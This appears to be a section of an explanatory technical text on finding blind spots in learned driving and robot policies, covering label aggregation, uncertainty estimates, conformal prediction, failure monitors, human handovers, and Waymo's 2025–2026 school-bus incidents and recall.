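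When the researchers set the threshold from the true base rate rather than the algorithm's underestimate, the forest trained on the imperfect expert also earned a much higher reward than the one trained on the perfect expert. In practice, nobody would know the true rate, but a representative sample of carefully checked situations could provide an estimate.

In some safe states, an imperfect policy always chose a slightly worse action than the expert, so every label was a mismatch. With only these labels, Dawid-Skene cannot identify such a state as safe.

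### Labels that share a cause

Raising *u* and *v* to the powers *b* and *g* treats every label as separate evidence, but labels from the same drive are often not separate. Suppose three of an observation's ten labels are "unacceptable", but all three come from consecutive frames of one brief takeover. With the rates used earlier, the formula gives a 74% chance of a blind spot. Counting the takeover once leaves one "unacceptable" label in eight, and the chance falls to about 7%.

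An engineer could keep one label per encounter, or give labels from the same encounter less weight. *BayesPath* (2026) does something similar in an AI system that identifies tissue on microscope slides. One model labels several views of each slide, and the system estimates the model's errors with a single Dawid-Skene table. In the exponents, it replaces the count of each label with that label's share of the total, so ten labels together carry the weight of one. The method recovered the model's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without the true answers.

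Using shares for the ten driving labels would lower the estimate from 74% to 13%. That is too cautious if the labels come from ten separate encounters, but if they are ten frames of one encounter, it is safer than treating them as independent. *BayesPath* also starts each slide from its own initial estimate instead of a shared base rate. Similarly, a car could start with a higher probability near a hospital.

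Labels from different people can also share a cause. If ten reviewers watch a video without sound, they will all miss any siren, so their unanimous approval is little more evidence than one reviewer's. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, study this problem in language models that judge text, which may make the same mistakes because they have similar designs and training data.

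Their theory shows that adding more judges does not necessarily reduce error. In one construction, each judge is right more often than not on both classes, but on one class the judges sometimes nearly all agree on the wrong answer. A method that assumes the judges are independent treats this agreement as overwhelming evidence, so adding judges does not lower its error rate. Modelling the dependence between judges can bring the error towards zero, because that degree of agreement identifies the class.

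The researchers instead borrow the Ising model from physics. It adds a term for each pair of judges that measures how strongly they tend to vote together, and this term can differ between the two classes. In tests with six language models, a weighted vote that assumes independence was 82% accurate on passage relevance, 72% on toxic comments and 61% on summaries. The Ising model raised these figures to 90%, 79% and 68%.

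The model is hard to apply to driving logs because it requires the same judges to label many of the same items, and most encounters have only one supervisor. A company could use it for a panel of reviewers, but if none of them had the sound recording, they would still have no evidence of the siren. Adding audio to the review would then help more than improving the formula.

### Error rates that vary or change

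Blind spots also differ in how often they lead to mistakes. An action may be wrong in 30% of the situations that produce one observation and 1% of those that produce another, but the algorithm gives both observations the same *u*.

The estimate can be badly wrong for the original ambulance log, which has 100 approvals and one objection. With a base rate of 10%, *u* at 30% and *v* at 5%, the formula puts the chance of a blind spot at less than one in a trillion. A blind spot with those rates would produce about 30 objections on average, so the single objection looks like noise. But if the feedback consists of corrections and *v* is zero, the same objection proves that the observation is a blind spot.

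That certainty holds only if the supervisor never interrupts needlessly. Suppose the supervisor interrupts one safe encounter in 200, and ambulances make up 1% of large white vehicles. Then *v* is 0.5%, *u* is about 1.5%, and the probability calculated from the log is 11%, hardly more than the 10% base rate.

The rates can also change over time. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in repeated evaluations of generative AI models. In its data, agreement with experts ranged from under 40% to over 80% across seven labellers, and two of those in the first round were absent from the second. The average label could therefore change because the labellers changed, even if the AI model did not.

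Their method sends some items to experts, then uses the experts' answers to set the starting values for EM and treats those answers as known while it runs. In later rounds without expert labels, the method reuses each labeller's estimated error rates. A car company could do the same by having specialists review a sample of encounters with full video and sound.

However, Ruan and colleagues assume that error rates are a property of the labeller and carry over to new tasks. In the blind-spot method, *u* also depends on how common the hidden exception is. If a fleet moves to a city where blind spots draw objections 10% of the time instead of 30%, the chance of a blind spot after ten approvals should be 6%. A system that kept the old rate would report 0.5%. The specialists would need to review new encounters in each city.

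### A model for rare and difficult cases

Singer and colleagues address the differences between items by giving each item its own difficulty. In their model, CC-Rasch, the probability that labeller *i* is right about item *j*, if its true class is *k*, is

1 / (1 + e^−(*ability of i on class k* − *difficulty of j for class k*)).

A supervisor could be good at recognising safe driving but poor at noticing blind spots, and some blind spots could be harder to notice than others. Dawid-Skene can represent this difference in skill if each supervisor has a separate table of error rates. It can't represent differences in difficulty between blind spots.

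The researchers compared methods on yes-or-no datasets in which one class was at least three times as common as the other. On average, the majority vote found 73.2% of the rarer class, Dawid-Skene 80.3% and CC-Rasch 88.8%. But CC-Rasch raised more false alarms than Dawid-Skene, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was slightly lower, at 80.2% compared with 81.4%. PLAT, an older method designed for rare classes, found 88.1% of the rarer class, with a balanced accuracy of 78.1%.

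They also gave Dawid-Skene the true answers for some items so that it could measure each labeller's errors directly. On the most imbalanced datasets, it still found fewer of the rare cases than CC-Rasch, which was given no true answers. Knowing how often each supervisor misses blind spots may therefore not be enough if some are much harder to notice than others.

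## Whether a policy's own uncertainty gives warning

The estimates in the last section need people to demonstrate the task or judge the policy. We would need less of their time if the policy's own uncertainty showed where it might be wrong. Several methods estimate this uncertainty, but most give little or no warning of a hidden exception such as the ambulance.

### Too little data and lasting disagreement

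A policy can be uncertain because it has seen too few examples. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. If one of 100 recorded drivers pulled over beside a large white vehicle, the true share could easily be 0.3% or 3%. With 10,000 records, the estimate would be accurate to about 0.1 percentage points.

Uncertainty can also remain because the records conflict and nothing in the observation explains why. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more records of the same kind don't reduce it.

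A hidden feature produces lasting disagreement, but so does harmless variation between drivers. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads. The coin may be fair, or the model may be unable to tell apart two coins with opposite biases. The prediction is right on average in both cases, but someone who could tell the biased coins apart could predict much better. Johnson and colleagues count this gap as epistemic uncertainty, although more records of the same kind wouldn't close it.

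In the original ambulance example, the simulator produces neither kind of uncertainty, because it provides many examples beside a large white vehicle and all of them support driving on. A standard estimate of the chance of something that has not happened in *n* trials is 1/(*n* + 2), which puts the chance of an exception at 0.1% after 1,000 examples and 0.0001% after a million. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that mistakes caused by missing features occur where the system has high confidence.

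### The spread of the predicted actions

The simplest warning signal comes from the probabilities that a policy assigns to its actions. A common measure of uncertainty is their entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is zero when one action has probability 1 and 1 bit when two actions each have probability 1/2.

If a policy learns from demonstrations to give "pull over" a 1% probability, its entropy is only 0.08 bits. An even choice between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right has an entropy of 1 bit, even if both routes are safe. An entropy threshold low enough to flag the large white vehicle would therefore also flag many harmless choices. A policy trained in the simulator without ambulances would have an entropy near zero and give no warning.

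Some policies output actions but not their probabilities, so engineers draw several actions and measure how much they differ. If each draw has a 1% chance of being "pull over", ten draws have a 10% chance of including it at least once, and 256 draws have a 92% chance. STAC, a method that compares successive batches of planned actions, uses 256 draws at each step. In tests reported in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, which is too slow for most driving decisions.

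A more elaborate measure of uncertainty doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) compared seven uncertainty scores for models that recognise what a person is doing, so that a robot can decide whether to act or defer. On a set of first-person recordings, the model was right 63.5% of the time. The scores gave a randomly chosen wrong prediction a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one only 65% to 67% of the time. When the robot acted equally often under each score, the scores led to nearly identical decisions.

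The threshold mattered much more. Acting only on the most confident 10% of predictions reduced the error rate from 36.5% to 19.9%, but about one in five of those predictions was still wrong.

### Disagreement among an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points. They all receive the same observation, and the spread of their predictions is the uncertainty score. Where training examples are scarce, the models tend to make different predictions, so their disagreement can reveal a shortage of data.

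With enough examples of the merged observation, every member learns to give "pull over" a probability of about 1%. If they train on squared error, they all move the car about 3 centimetres. Training each member on a different random sample of 1,000 records would make their probabilities vary by about 0.3 percentage points, but they would vary less with larger samples. If they train in the simulator without ambulances, they all learn to drive on.

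Members may still disagree about a real ambulance if its light bar is visible in the input. Because the light bar played no part in training, it may affect each network differently. That disagreement could be a useful warning, but the networks may all ignore the light bar.

Johnson and colleagues tested an ensemble of eight networks on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. The ensemble's estimate of its own squared error was 0.014, but the actual error was 0.053. When the researchers made the task harder by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture, the actual error rose to 0.148, while the estimate stayed at 0.014. The networks' predictions were similar even though they had all missed the same patterns.

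One of Gaus and colleagues' seven scores used a three-member ensemble, and it led to almost the same decisions as entropy from a single model.

### Detecting unfamiliar observations

A novelty detector measures how far an observation is from those in the training data, regardless of whether the actions vary. One of the scores that Xu and colleagues tested, logpZO, learns to turn familiar observations into random noise with a known distribution. If a new observation produces noise that is unlikely under that distribution, the detector treats the observation as unfamiliar. Another score, RND, is the error a network makes in copying a fixed random network after being trained to do so on familiar data.

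Neither score measures whether an unfamiliar detail matters. Trees of a new colour can trigger an alarm, while an ambulance that looks like a familiar white van triggers none. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that detecting an outlier requires features that distinguish it, which the car lacks here. Blind spots can also cover large, common parts of what the policy observes, such as every large white vehicle, and these observations don't look unusual.

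The robot tests show that harmless changes can cause false alarms. One task was to wipe up a spill, and the demonstrations contained only white and grey towels. With a green towel, one policy still succeeded in 76% of 50 runs and another in 52%. In altered settings like this, many detectors did worse when calibrated only on familiar runs, and sometimes flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues add that some of these runs were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

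The detectors could also respond to the wrong part of the input. Some responded more to simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than to the camera images. A car's detector might respond to speed and road position but not to a light bar.

FIPER, a method from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), raises an alarm when several observations in a row are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. Requiring both can prevent an alarm when an observation is unfamiliar but the policy's actions have low uncertainty. It wouldn't help with the ambulance that looks like a van, because the observation is familiar and the action uncertainty is low.

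### Predicting two answers to the same question

Johnson and colleagues' method can distinguish a hidden fact from harmless variation. It requires two people to respond independently to the same situation. A model learns to predict the first person's answer from the observation, then the second person's from the observation and the first answer. If the first answer helps the model predict the second, it contains information the model lacked.

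Let *p* be the probability that the first driver pulls over, and *p*′ the probability that the second driver pulls over if the first one did. The table gives both probabilities for a large white vehicle. The last row assumes, as before, that 80% of drivers yield to ambulances and 0.5% pull over needlessly beside other vehicles.

| Reason that drivers pull over | *p* | *p*′ |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation, with no hidden fact | 1% | 1% |
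| An ambulance in 1% of cases, and no driver errors | 1% | 100% |
| An ambulance in 1% of cases, with driver errors | 1.3% | 50% |

The spread of the predicted actions is the same in the first two rows, but *p*′ separates them. The method estimates how much the true probability of pulling over varies between situations that look alike to the model:

variance = *p*(*p*′ − *p*).

This is zero for random variation. It is 0.0099 for hidden ambulances with no driver errors, because the model predicts a 1% chance of pulling over when the true chance is either 0% or 100%.

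The method also gives each action a confidence, *C* = *p*/*p*′, where both probabilities refer to that action. For driving on, *C* = 0.99/1 = 0.99. If the model predicts pairs accurately, 1 − *C* is an upper limit on the chance that experts would never take the action in the true situation. Here the limit is 1%, which equals the share of ambulances. The limit holds on average over many cases, and it covers only actions that experts never take. If some expert drivers fail to yield, driving on beside an ambulance does not count as an error under this definition.

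In the photograph test, the better of the two pair-predicting models estimated its squared error at 0.054, and the actual error was 0.052. On the harder version, it estimated 0.153, and the actual error was 0.150. The estimates were less reliable for written answers. *C* cannot exceed 1 for a perfectly calibrated model, but on these answers it sometimes did, and in rare cases it reached about 10,000.

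A simple navigation game is closer to the ambulance example. The player can take a shortcut across a frozen lake, but part of the ice is unsafe. The experts always know which part, but the model is shown it only half the time. Johnson and colleagues trained the model on pairs of expert routes with the unsafe patch in the same place. They then rejected any of the model's routes whose *C* differed from 1 by more than 0.05. The remaining routes went around the lake when the patch was hidden, but could still use the shortcut when it was visible.

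A 5% limit would not protect the ambulance, because driving on has only a 1% chance of being wrong. The limit would have to be below 1%, and the car would then reject driving on beside every large white vehicle. The method can show that something is missing, but it can't identify which vehicle is the ambulance.

Driving logs rarely contain suitable pairs. Two frames from the same driver aren't independent, since the driver's habits or mistakes affect both. Two drivers on the same street may influence each other. Two encounters with similar vehicles don't work either, because one vehicle may be an ambulance and the other a van. A company could instead show a full recording, with sound and a rear view, to two people separately and ask each what they would do. The model would receive only what the car observes. The company would need new human answers, but nobody would have to judge the policy.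 If 1% of the vehicles were ambulances, only about ten of 1,000 pairs would involve one.

### What a 95% guarantee covers

Conformal prediction uses a model's predictions to produce a set of actions that should contain the right one. The engineer sets aside *n* cases with known answers and scores how badly the right action fits each prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that action. For a 95% guarantee, the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position 0.95(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff. In a new case, the set contains every action whose score doesn't exceed the cutoff.

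If new cases come from the same mix as the held-out cases, the set contains the right action at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets tend to be larger. The car could act when the set contains one action and ask for help when it contains several.

But the guarantee is an average over all cases. Suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters involve ambulances. A 95% guarantee requires the sets to contain the right action in 9,500 encounters. They can omit it in all 100 ambulance encounters and still meet that requirement if they contain it in 9,500 of the other 9,900, or about 96%.

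The merged observation leads to this kind of failure. Suppose the engineer sets aside 1,000 encounters, and the policy always gives "drive on" a probability of 99%. The score is 0.01 in the 990 encounters with ordinary vehicles and 0.99 in the ten with ambulances. The cutoff is the score at position 951, which is 0.01. Every set therefore contains only "drive on", so the method is right in 99% of encounters but wrong in every encounter with an ambulance. For a 99.5% guarantee, the cutoff moves to position 996, where the score is 0.99. Every set now contains both actions, so the car asks for help beside every large white vehicle.

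### Guarantees for separate groups

An engineer can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, such as ambulances or driving at night, and get a 95% guarantee within each one. This requires at least 19 cases per group, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99. If an ambulance appears once every 56 hours, collecting 19 cases takes about 1,060 hours of driving, and collecting 99 takes about 5,500.

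Even 19 cases give only a rough result. The guarantee averages over all the samples the engineer might have drawn, and the cutoff from one sample of 19 has about a 14% chance of covering fewer than 90% of future ambulances. A guarantee for a group can also fail for a smaller group within it. If 3% of emergency vehicles are unmarked police cars, a 95% guarantee for emergency vehicles can hold while the system misses every unmarked police car.

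The car can use a separate cutoff only for situations it can recognise. It can recognise night-time, but it can't apply an ambulance cutoff to an ambulance that it misclassifies as a van. A separate cutoff for each action avoids this problem. The engineer calculates the cutoff for "pull over" using only cases in which pulling over was right. Those cases all have a score of 0.99, so the cutoff is 0.99 and "pull over" enters the set whenever the car is beside a large white vehicle. The guarantee now covers ambulances, but the car requests help about 100 times for each ambulance.

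### Failure detectors for robots

Researchers have built several of these signals into monitors that raise an alarm while a robot is working. Many of these monitors set their alarm thresholds by conformal prediction, calibrated on successful runs. If new successful runs resemble the calibration runs, at most a chosen share of them will trigger a false alarm. The guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet it.

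Xu and colleagues tested monitors that need no examples of failure. The simulated tasks included placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two robot arms, and the real-robot tasks were folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. When the best score was picked for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. An engineer would have to choose a score before knowing which one worked best.

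*SAFE* (2025) describes a detector that learns from successful and failed runs, using the internal features of vision-language-action models that control robots. For the two models that also gave probabilities for their actions, the detector rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 77% of the time on tasks it had not trained on. Scores based on the action probabilities did so only 54% to 62% of the time. The internal features therefore contain information about failure that those scores do not capture.

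That information can become less useful when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of detector on real robots with new objects, clutter and different lighting. Its F1 scores for two policies, averaged over nine alarm settings, were 0.41 and 0.75. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, because most runs failed. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration raised its scores to 0.54 and 0.81, which was still worse than always predicting failure for the first policy.

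*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines two detectors. One checks the current camera images for signs of failure, and the other predicts whether the robot's planned actions will lead to failure. The paper compares this monitor with eight others. The table gives detection and false-alarm rates for two policies in simulation, averaged over five alarm settings. The paper doesn't list these rates separately, so they are calculated from its other scores.

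| Monitor | Main signal | π₀: failures detected | π₀: false alarms | π₀.₅: failures detected | π₀.₅: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | Changes between planned actions | 94% | 79% | 75% | 64% |
| Diff-DAgger | Error in generating the action | 99% | 93% | 78% | 66% |
| RND | Unfamiliar input | 84% | 9% | 50% | 3% |
| logpZO | Unfamiliar input | 84% | 12% | 70% | 15% |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar input and uncertain actions | 85% | 12% | 85% | 22% |
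| SAFE-MLP | The policy's internal features | 84% | 11% | 55% | 22% |
| ReAP | Current images and predicted results | 78% | 5% | 86% | 29% |

Diff-DAgger detected almost every failure of π₀ but raised an alarm in 93% of successful runs. Several other monitors raised far fewer false alarms, but their results varied between policies, and the policies performed different tasks. Across the four combinations of policy and benchmark, ReAP detected about 78% of failures and raised false alarms in about 18% of successful runs. On three real tasks, its average balanced accuracy was 0.804.

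A monitor can also detect failures accurately but late. On another policy, FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.808, but its alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed run, with missed failures counted as 100%. By the time an alarm came that late, a car might already have blocked the ambulance.

Failures were common in these tests. If they happened only in rare exceptions, a larger share of the alarms would be false, making them harder to tolerate. If a car's monitor had ReAP's average detection and false-alarm rates and 1% of encounters involved a failure, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. If 0.1% of encounters involved a failure, fewer than 0.5% of its alarms would be correct.

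These monitors are also designed to detect a different kind of failure. A robot arm that drops an object or misses its grasp fails visibly, but a car blocking an ambulance may be driving smoothly in its lane. A detector trained on failed runs could learn from such encounters only if someone labeled them as failures and its input contained a clue, such as the siren. Xu and colleagues suggest that sound could help monitors detect failures sooner.

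## Asking a person for help, in experiments and on the road

When a monitor raises an alarm, a driverless car can ask a person what to do. But the car may have to wait in traffic for the answer, somebody has to be on duty to give it, and the answer may be wrong. Whether the car should ask depends on these drawbacks and on the chance that its policy is about to make a mistake.

### When a question is worth its cost

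Let *p* be the chance that the policy's action is wrong in the current situation, *M* the cost of that mistake and *c* the cost of a question. If the car acts alone, its expected cost is *pM*. If it asks a person who is always right, the cost is *c*. The car should therefore ask when

*p* > *c*/*M*.

If a mistake costs 1,000 times as much as a question, the car should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.1%.

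Real helpers sometimes get it wrong. If the helper errs at rate *h* and the car always follows the answer, asking costs *c* + *hM*, so the car should ask when

(*p* − *h*)*M* > *c*, or *p* > *h* + *c*/*M*.

With a helper who errs 5% of the time, the threshold for asking rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. In 1,000 situations where the policy has a 1% chance of a mistake, it would make about 10 mistakes alone, while the helper would make about 50. The threshold hardly changes when mistakes are more serious, and is still 5.01% if a mistake is 10,000 times as bad as asking a question.

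The rate *h* has to be the helper's error rate in the kind of situation the car is in. Suppose a helper misses 5% of ambulances but never mistakes a white car for one. If 1% of large white vehicles are ambulances, the helper is wrong about 0.05% of large white vehicles. The threshold is then 0.15%, well below the policy's 1% chance of a mistake, so the car should ask beside every large white vehicle. Asking about 1,000 vehicles would be as bad as making one mistake, but would prevent 9.5 mistakes on average.

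The rule uses the chance that the next action is wrong, which is lower than the chance that the observation is a blind spot. In the earlier example with corrections, an observation with ten approvals and no objections had about a 0.4% chance of a mistake. If the helper is perfect and a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a question, the car should still ask. After thirty approvals, the chance is about 0.05%, and the car should act alone. After one objection, the chance is 10%, which justifies asking even the helper who errs 5% of the time.

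### Asking a perfect oracle in FlappyBird

In their 2018 experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues let the policy query a simulated oracle during play. Whenever the blind-spot model flagged an observation, the oracle supplied the best action for that step, and the policy then continued on its own. In FlappyBird, where the penalty for flying high near a low copper pipe is 100 points, the oracle had access to each pipe's material and never made a mistake. The table shows the rewards and how often the policy queried the oracle.

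| How the policy decided when to ask | Lenient oracle: reward | Lenient oracle: time asking | Strict oracle: reward | Strict oracle: time asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asked | 12.66 | 100% | 12.69 | 100% |
| Learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% | −147.21 | 21% |
| Learned from demonstrations alone | −186.46 | 23% | −197.84 | 20% |
| Learned from demonstrations with review | −373.46 | 5% | −151.15 | 25% |
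| Never asked | −316.17 | 0% | −318.77 | 0% |

With a lenient oracle, a policy that learned from corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, although it asked only 14% of the time. A policy that learned from demonstrations alone asked more questions and closed 39% of the gap.

These rewards subtract nothing for questions, so always asking a perfect oracle is bound to score highest. Suppose that asking at every step lowered the score by *K* points over a game, and that asking 14% of the time lowered it by 0.14*K*. The policy that learned from corrections would then beat constant asking if *K* were above about 161, and never asking if *K* were below about 1,362.

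The researchers set the model's threshold as if a missed blind spot and a needless question were equally bad. They point out that a lower threshold would earn more reward but lead to more questions. If each question carried a one-point penalty, the rule above would justify asking whenever the chance of a mistake was above 1%, given the 100-point penalty for a mistake.

When the oracle was lenient, training on reviewed demonstrations gave worse results than never asking for help. The reviewer accepted flying high at the start of the approach to a copper pipe, so the bird climbed without asking and reached the dangerous area near the pipe, which the demonstrations didn't cover. The review didn't cause this problem with a strict oracle, because a strict reviewer objects to flying high from the start of the approach.

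The missing data explain why the lenient review gave so little protection, but not why the reward was 57 points lower than with no questions. Ramakrishnan and colleagues don't explain that difference, and they report the rewards without margins of error, so some of it may be due to chance.

In Catcher, the model trained only on a lenient oracle's demonstrations was poor at identifying blind spots, but its queries were still useful. It queried the oracle while the paddle was far from the bad fruit, and the oracle told it to move away. The policy earned more reward with these queries than without them, though it needed more queries than with the model trained on corrections.

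### Choosing between two fallible drivers

In the 2019 follow-up paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the helper is no longer perfect but has blind spots too, and that these differ from the policy's. Their system has to learn where the person and the policy are each likely to go wrong before the two share control.

One of their tests used a simulated three-lane highway, where the available actions were to move left, move right or stay in lane. The policy trained in a simulator with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The human driver, also simulated, gave demonstrations in a world without trucks. The final test had both trucks and ambulances, so the policy had blind spots near ambulances and the human had them near trucks.

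The policy's input included the position of the nearest ambulance in each lane, but the policy had learned to ignore it. Its input also included 20 features describing trees, which were green in the simulator and red everywhere else.

The system therefore starts by finding the features that the human uses and the policy does not. It trains a simple model to predict the human's actions from all the features and keeps those that the model uses. It then removes features that add nothing to what the policy already uses. For example, if the policy has a proximity sensor that measures the distance to the car in front, a camera-based car detector may add nothing. The system should keep the ambulance features, because they help to predict when the human changes lanes, and remove the colour of the trees.

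The system uses the remaining features to interpret disagreements in the demonstrations. If the two drivers would act differently and one of these features is present, such as a nearby ambulance, the system labels the situation a blind spot of the policy. If none is present, it assumes the human made a random error.

The system looks for the human's blind spots in the simulator, where it treats the policy's actions as perfect. It predicts what the human would do in each simulated situation and scores that action with the policy's own estimates of long-run reward. If the human's action scores much lower than the policy's, the system labels the situation a human blind spot.

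The simulator produces far more data than the demonstrations, so pooling the two would make the human's blind spots look too common. Let αₐ be the share of real situations in which only the policy has a blind spot, αₕ the share in which only the human has one, and αₙ the share in which neither does. The researchers estimate them from three equations:

share of simulated situations that are human blind spots = αₕ / (αₕ + αₙ)

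share of demonstrated situations that are policy blind spots = αₐ / (αₐ + αₙ)

αₐ + αₕ + αₙ = 1.

If the first share is 20% and the second is 10%, only the policy has a blind spot in about 8% of real situations, only the human has one in 18%, and neither has one in 73%. The system resamples its data to match these proportions, then trains one random forest to predict the policy's blind spots and another to predict the human's.

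The policy drives if its estimated probability of a blind spot is no higher than the human's, and otherwise the human drives. This is like the asking rule with *c* set to zero, so even a tiny difference can change who drives. The researchers chose this simple scheme to test the predictions, and they mention alternatives such as keeping the number of handovers low.

On the highway, this shared control earned far more reward than either driver alone. With enough demonstrations, it matched a handover rule learned by trial and error in the real-world version of the game. When the researchers skipped the step that removes irrelevant features, the system treated the red trees as a sign of the policy's blind spots. Since red trees were everywhere, it always gave the human control and did no better than the human alone.

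The researchers also made the human driver make random errors. Reward fell, but the system still did better than the alternatives because it had learned to let the policy drive when neither driver seemed to have a blind spot. It even beat the rule learned by trial and error, which had been trained with a human who made no random errors.

The equations leave out situations in which both drivers have a blind spot. If neither recognises an unmarked police car, the system gives control to whichever driver has the lower estimate, even if the estimates are 90% and 95%. A safer system would need another option, such as slowing down or asking someone with better information. Handing over control may not help even when the system correctly identifies one driver's blind spot. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that with too many ambulances nearby, there may be no safe action left for either driver.

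Like the 2018 method, this one needs some cue in the input. Ramakrishnan and colleagues write that if a feature can detect 30% of ambulances, the system can learn to hand over control for those. The policy would keep driving beside the other 70% unless something else in the input correlated with their presence.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Driverless cars' encounters with stopped school buses tested both a fix for an exception and the cars' ability to get help from a person. US drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but human drivers often don't. In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars began attracting attention for passing such buses.

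According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on 22 September 2025 and stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, passing close to the children. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

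Waymo explains the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car could then drive on to get out of the way, even though the rule for school buses was to stay stopped.

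On 30 October, Waymo decided to correct this without waiting for its next regular release. It installed new software on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new version no longer prioritises making way over staying stopped for a bus with active signals. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

The defect may not explain every case. Waymo blames software that dates from August, but the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents in Atlanta since May.

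Austin's school district, Austin ISD, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. It complained to Waymo that five of them came after the company's 5 November letter, which said updates were in place to solve the problem. Waymo was still installing the software then, so some of those cars may not have had it.

The district also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) gives the hours as 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Keeping the cars off the road would have avoided the risk without requiring them to recognise a bus's signals or ask anyone about them, but Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports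 that the company refused because it thought its fixes were sufficient. Its chief safety officer told KSAT that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect.

The violations continued on 1 December, when a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was picking up students. The district's police chief told FOX Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*) that the bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. The car therefore probably had enough time to react.

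Another incident on 19 December brought the district's count to at least 22. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* quotes Waymo as saying that it had worked with the district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", and as claiming "material improvement" since the update. The data collection suggests that Waymo wanted to check how well its cars recognise the signals, which is a different problem from the one in the recall. The company didn't explain what it had found.

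The district's figures fit Waymo's claim that its cars had improved. Education Week (2026) reports that the count had risen to 23 when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency, began its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Four new violations in about two months, including the winter holidays, is a much lower rate than 1.5 a week. But the numbers are small, so chance could explain part of the drop, as could school closures.

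### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

A Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistant when it is unsure what to do. The assistants give advice but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", Waymo said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US team that responds to crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car.

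One such question came up in Austin just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped in daylight and clear weather to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and that three other vehicles then passed the bus.

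The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed while the car waited. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. The vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed.

The car would have been right to stay where it was, so following the answer caused the violation. The asking rule above doesn't quite fit this case, because it assumes that the policy's mistakes and the helper's are equally bad. Here, if the car stayed stopped when the signals were off, it would waste some time, but if the assistant wrongly told it to go, it might hit a child.

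Suppose that passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as a needless wait, and that the car estimates a 50% chance that the bus's signals are on. On average, staying put is then as bad as half a needless wait. If the assistant misses 5% of active signals, following the answer is as bad, on average, as about 25 needless waits. Even if asking has no downside, the car should follow a "No" only if the assistant misses fewer than about one active signal in 1,000. The calculation changes if the bus may be parked for hours, because waiting gets worse the longer it lasts.

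A car can also treat the answer as evidence and combine it with its own sensor data. Suppose the sensor data give a 90% chance that the signals are on, and the assistant is wrong 5% of the time whether they are on or off. By Bayes' rule, a "No" reduces the odds from 9 to 1 to about 0.47 to 1, which leaves a 32% chance that they are on. The car should keep waiting if passing a bus with its signals on is more than about twice as bad as waiting needlessly.

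Waymo and six other companies told US Senator Edward Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks the Austin incident casts doubt on that claim. In that incident, the car followed an answer that its own sensors should have given it reason to question. The NTSB hasn't reported how confident the car was about the signals.

The NTSB also did not explain in its preliminary report of 3 March 2026 why the assistant answered "No". If the assistant misread a clear video, better training or a second opinion might have prevented the mistake. If the video didn't show the lights clearly, a second assistant watching it might have made the same mistake. The 2019 method leaves out a similar case, in which the policy and its helper share a blind spot.

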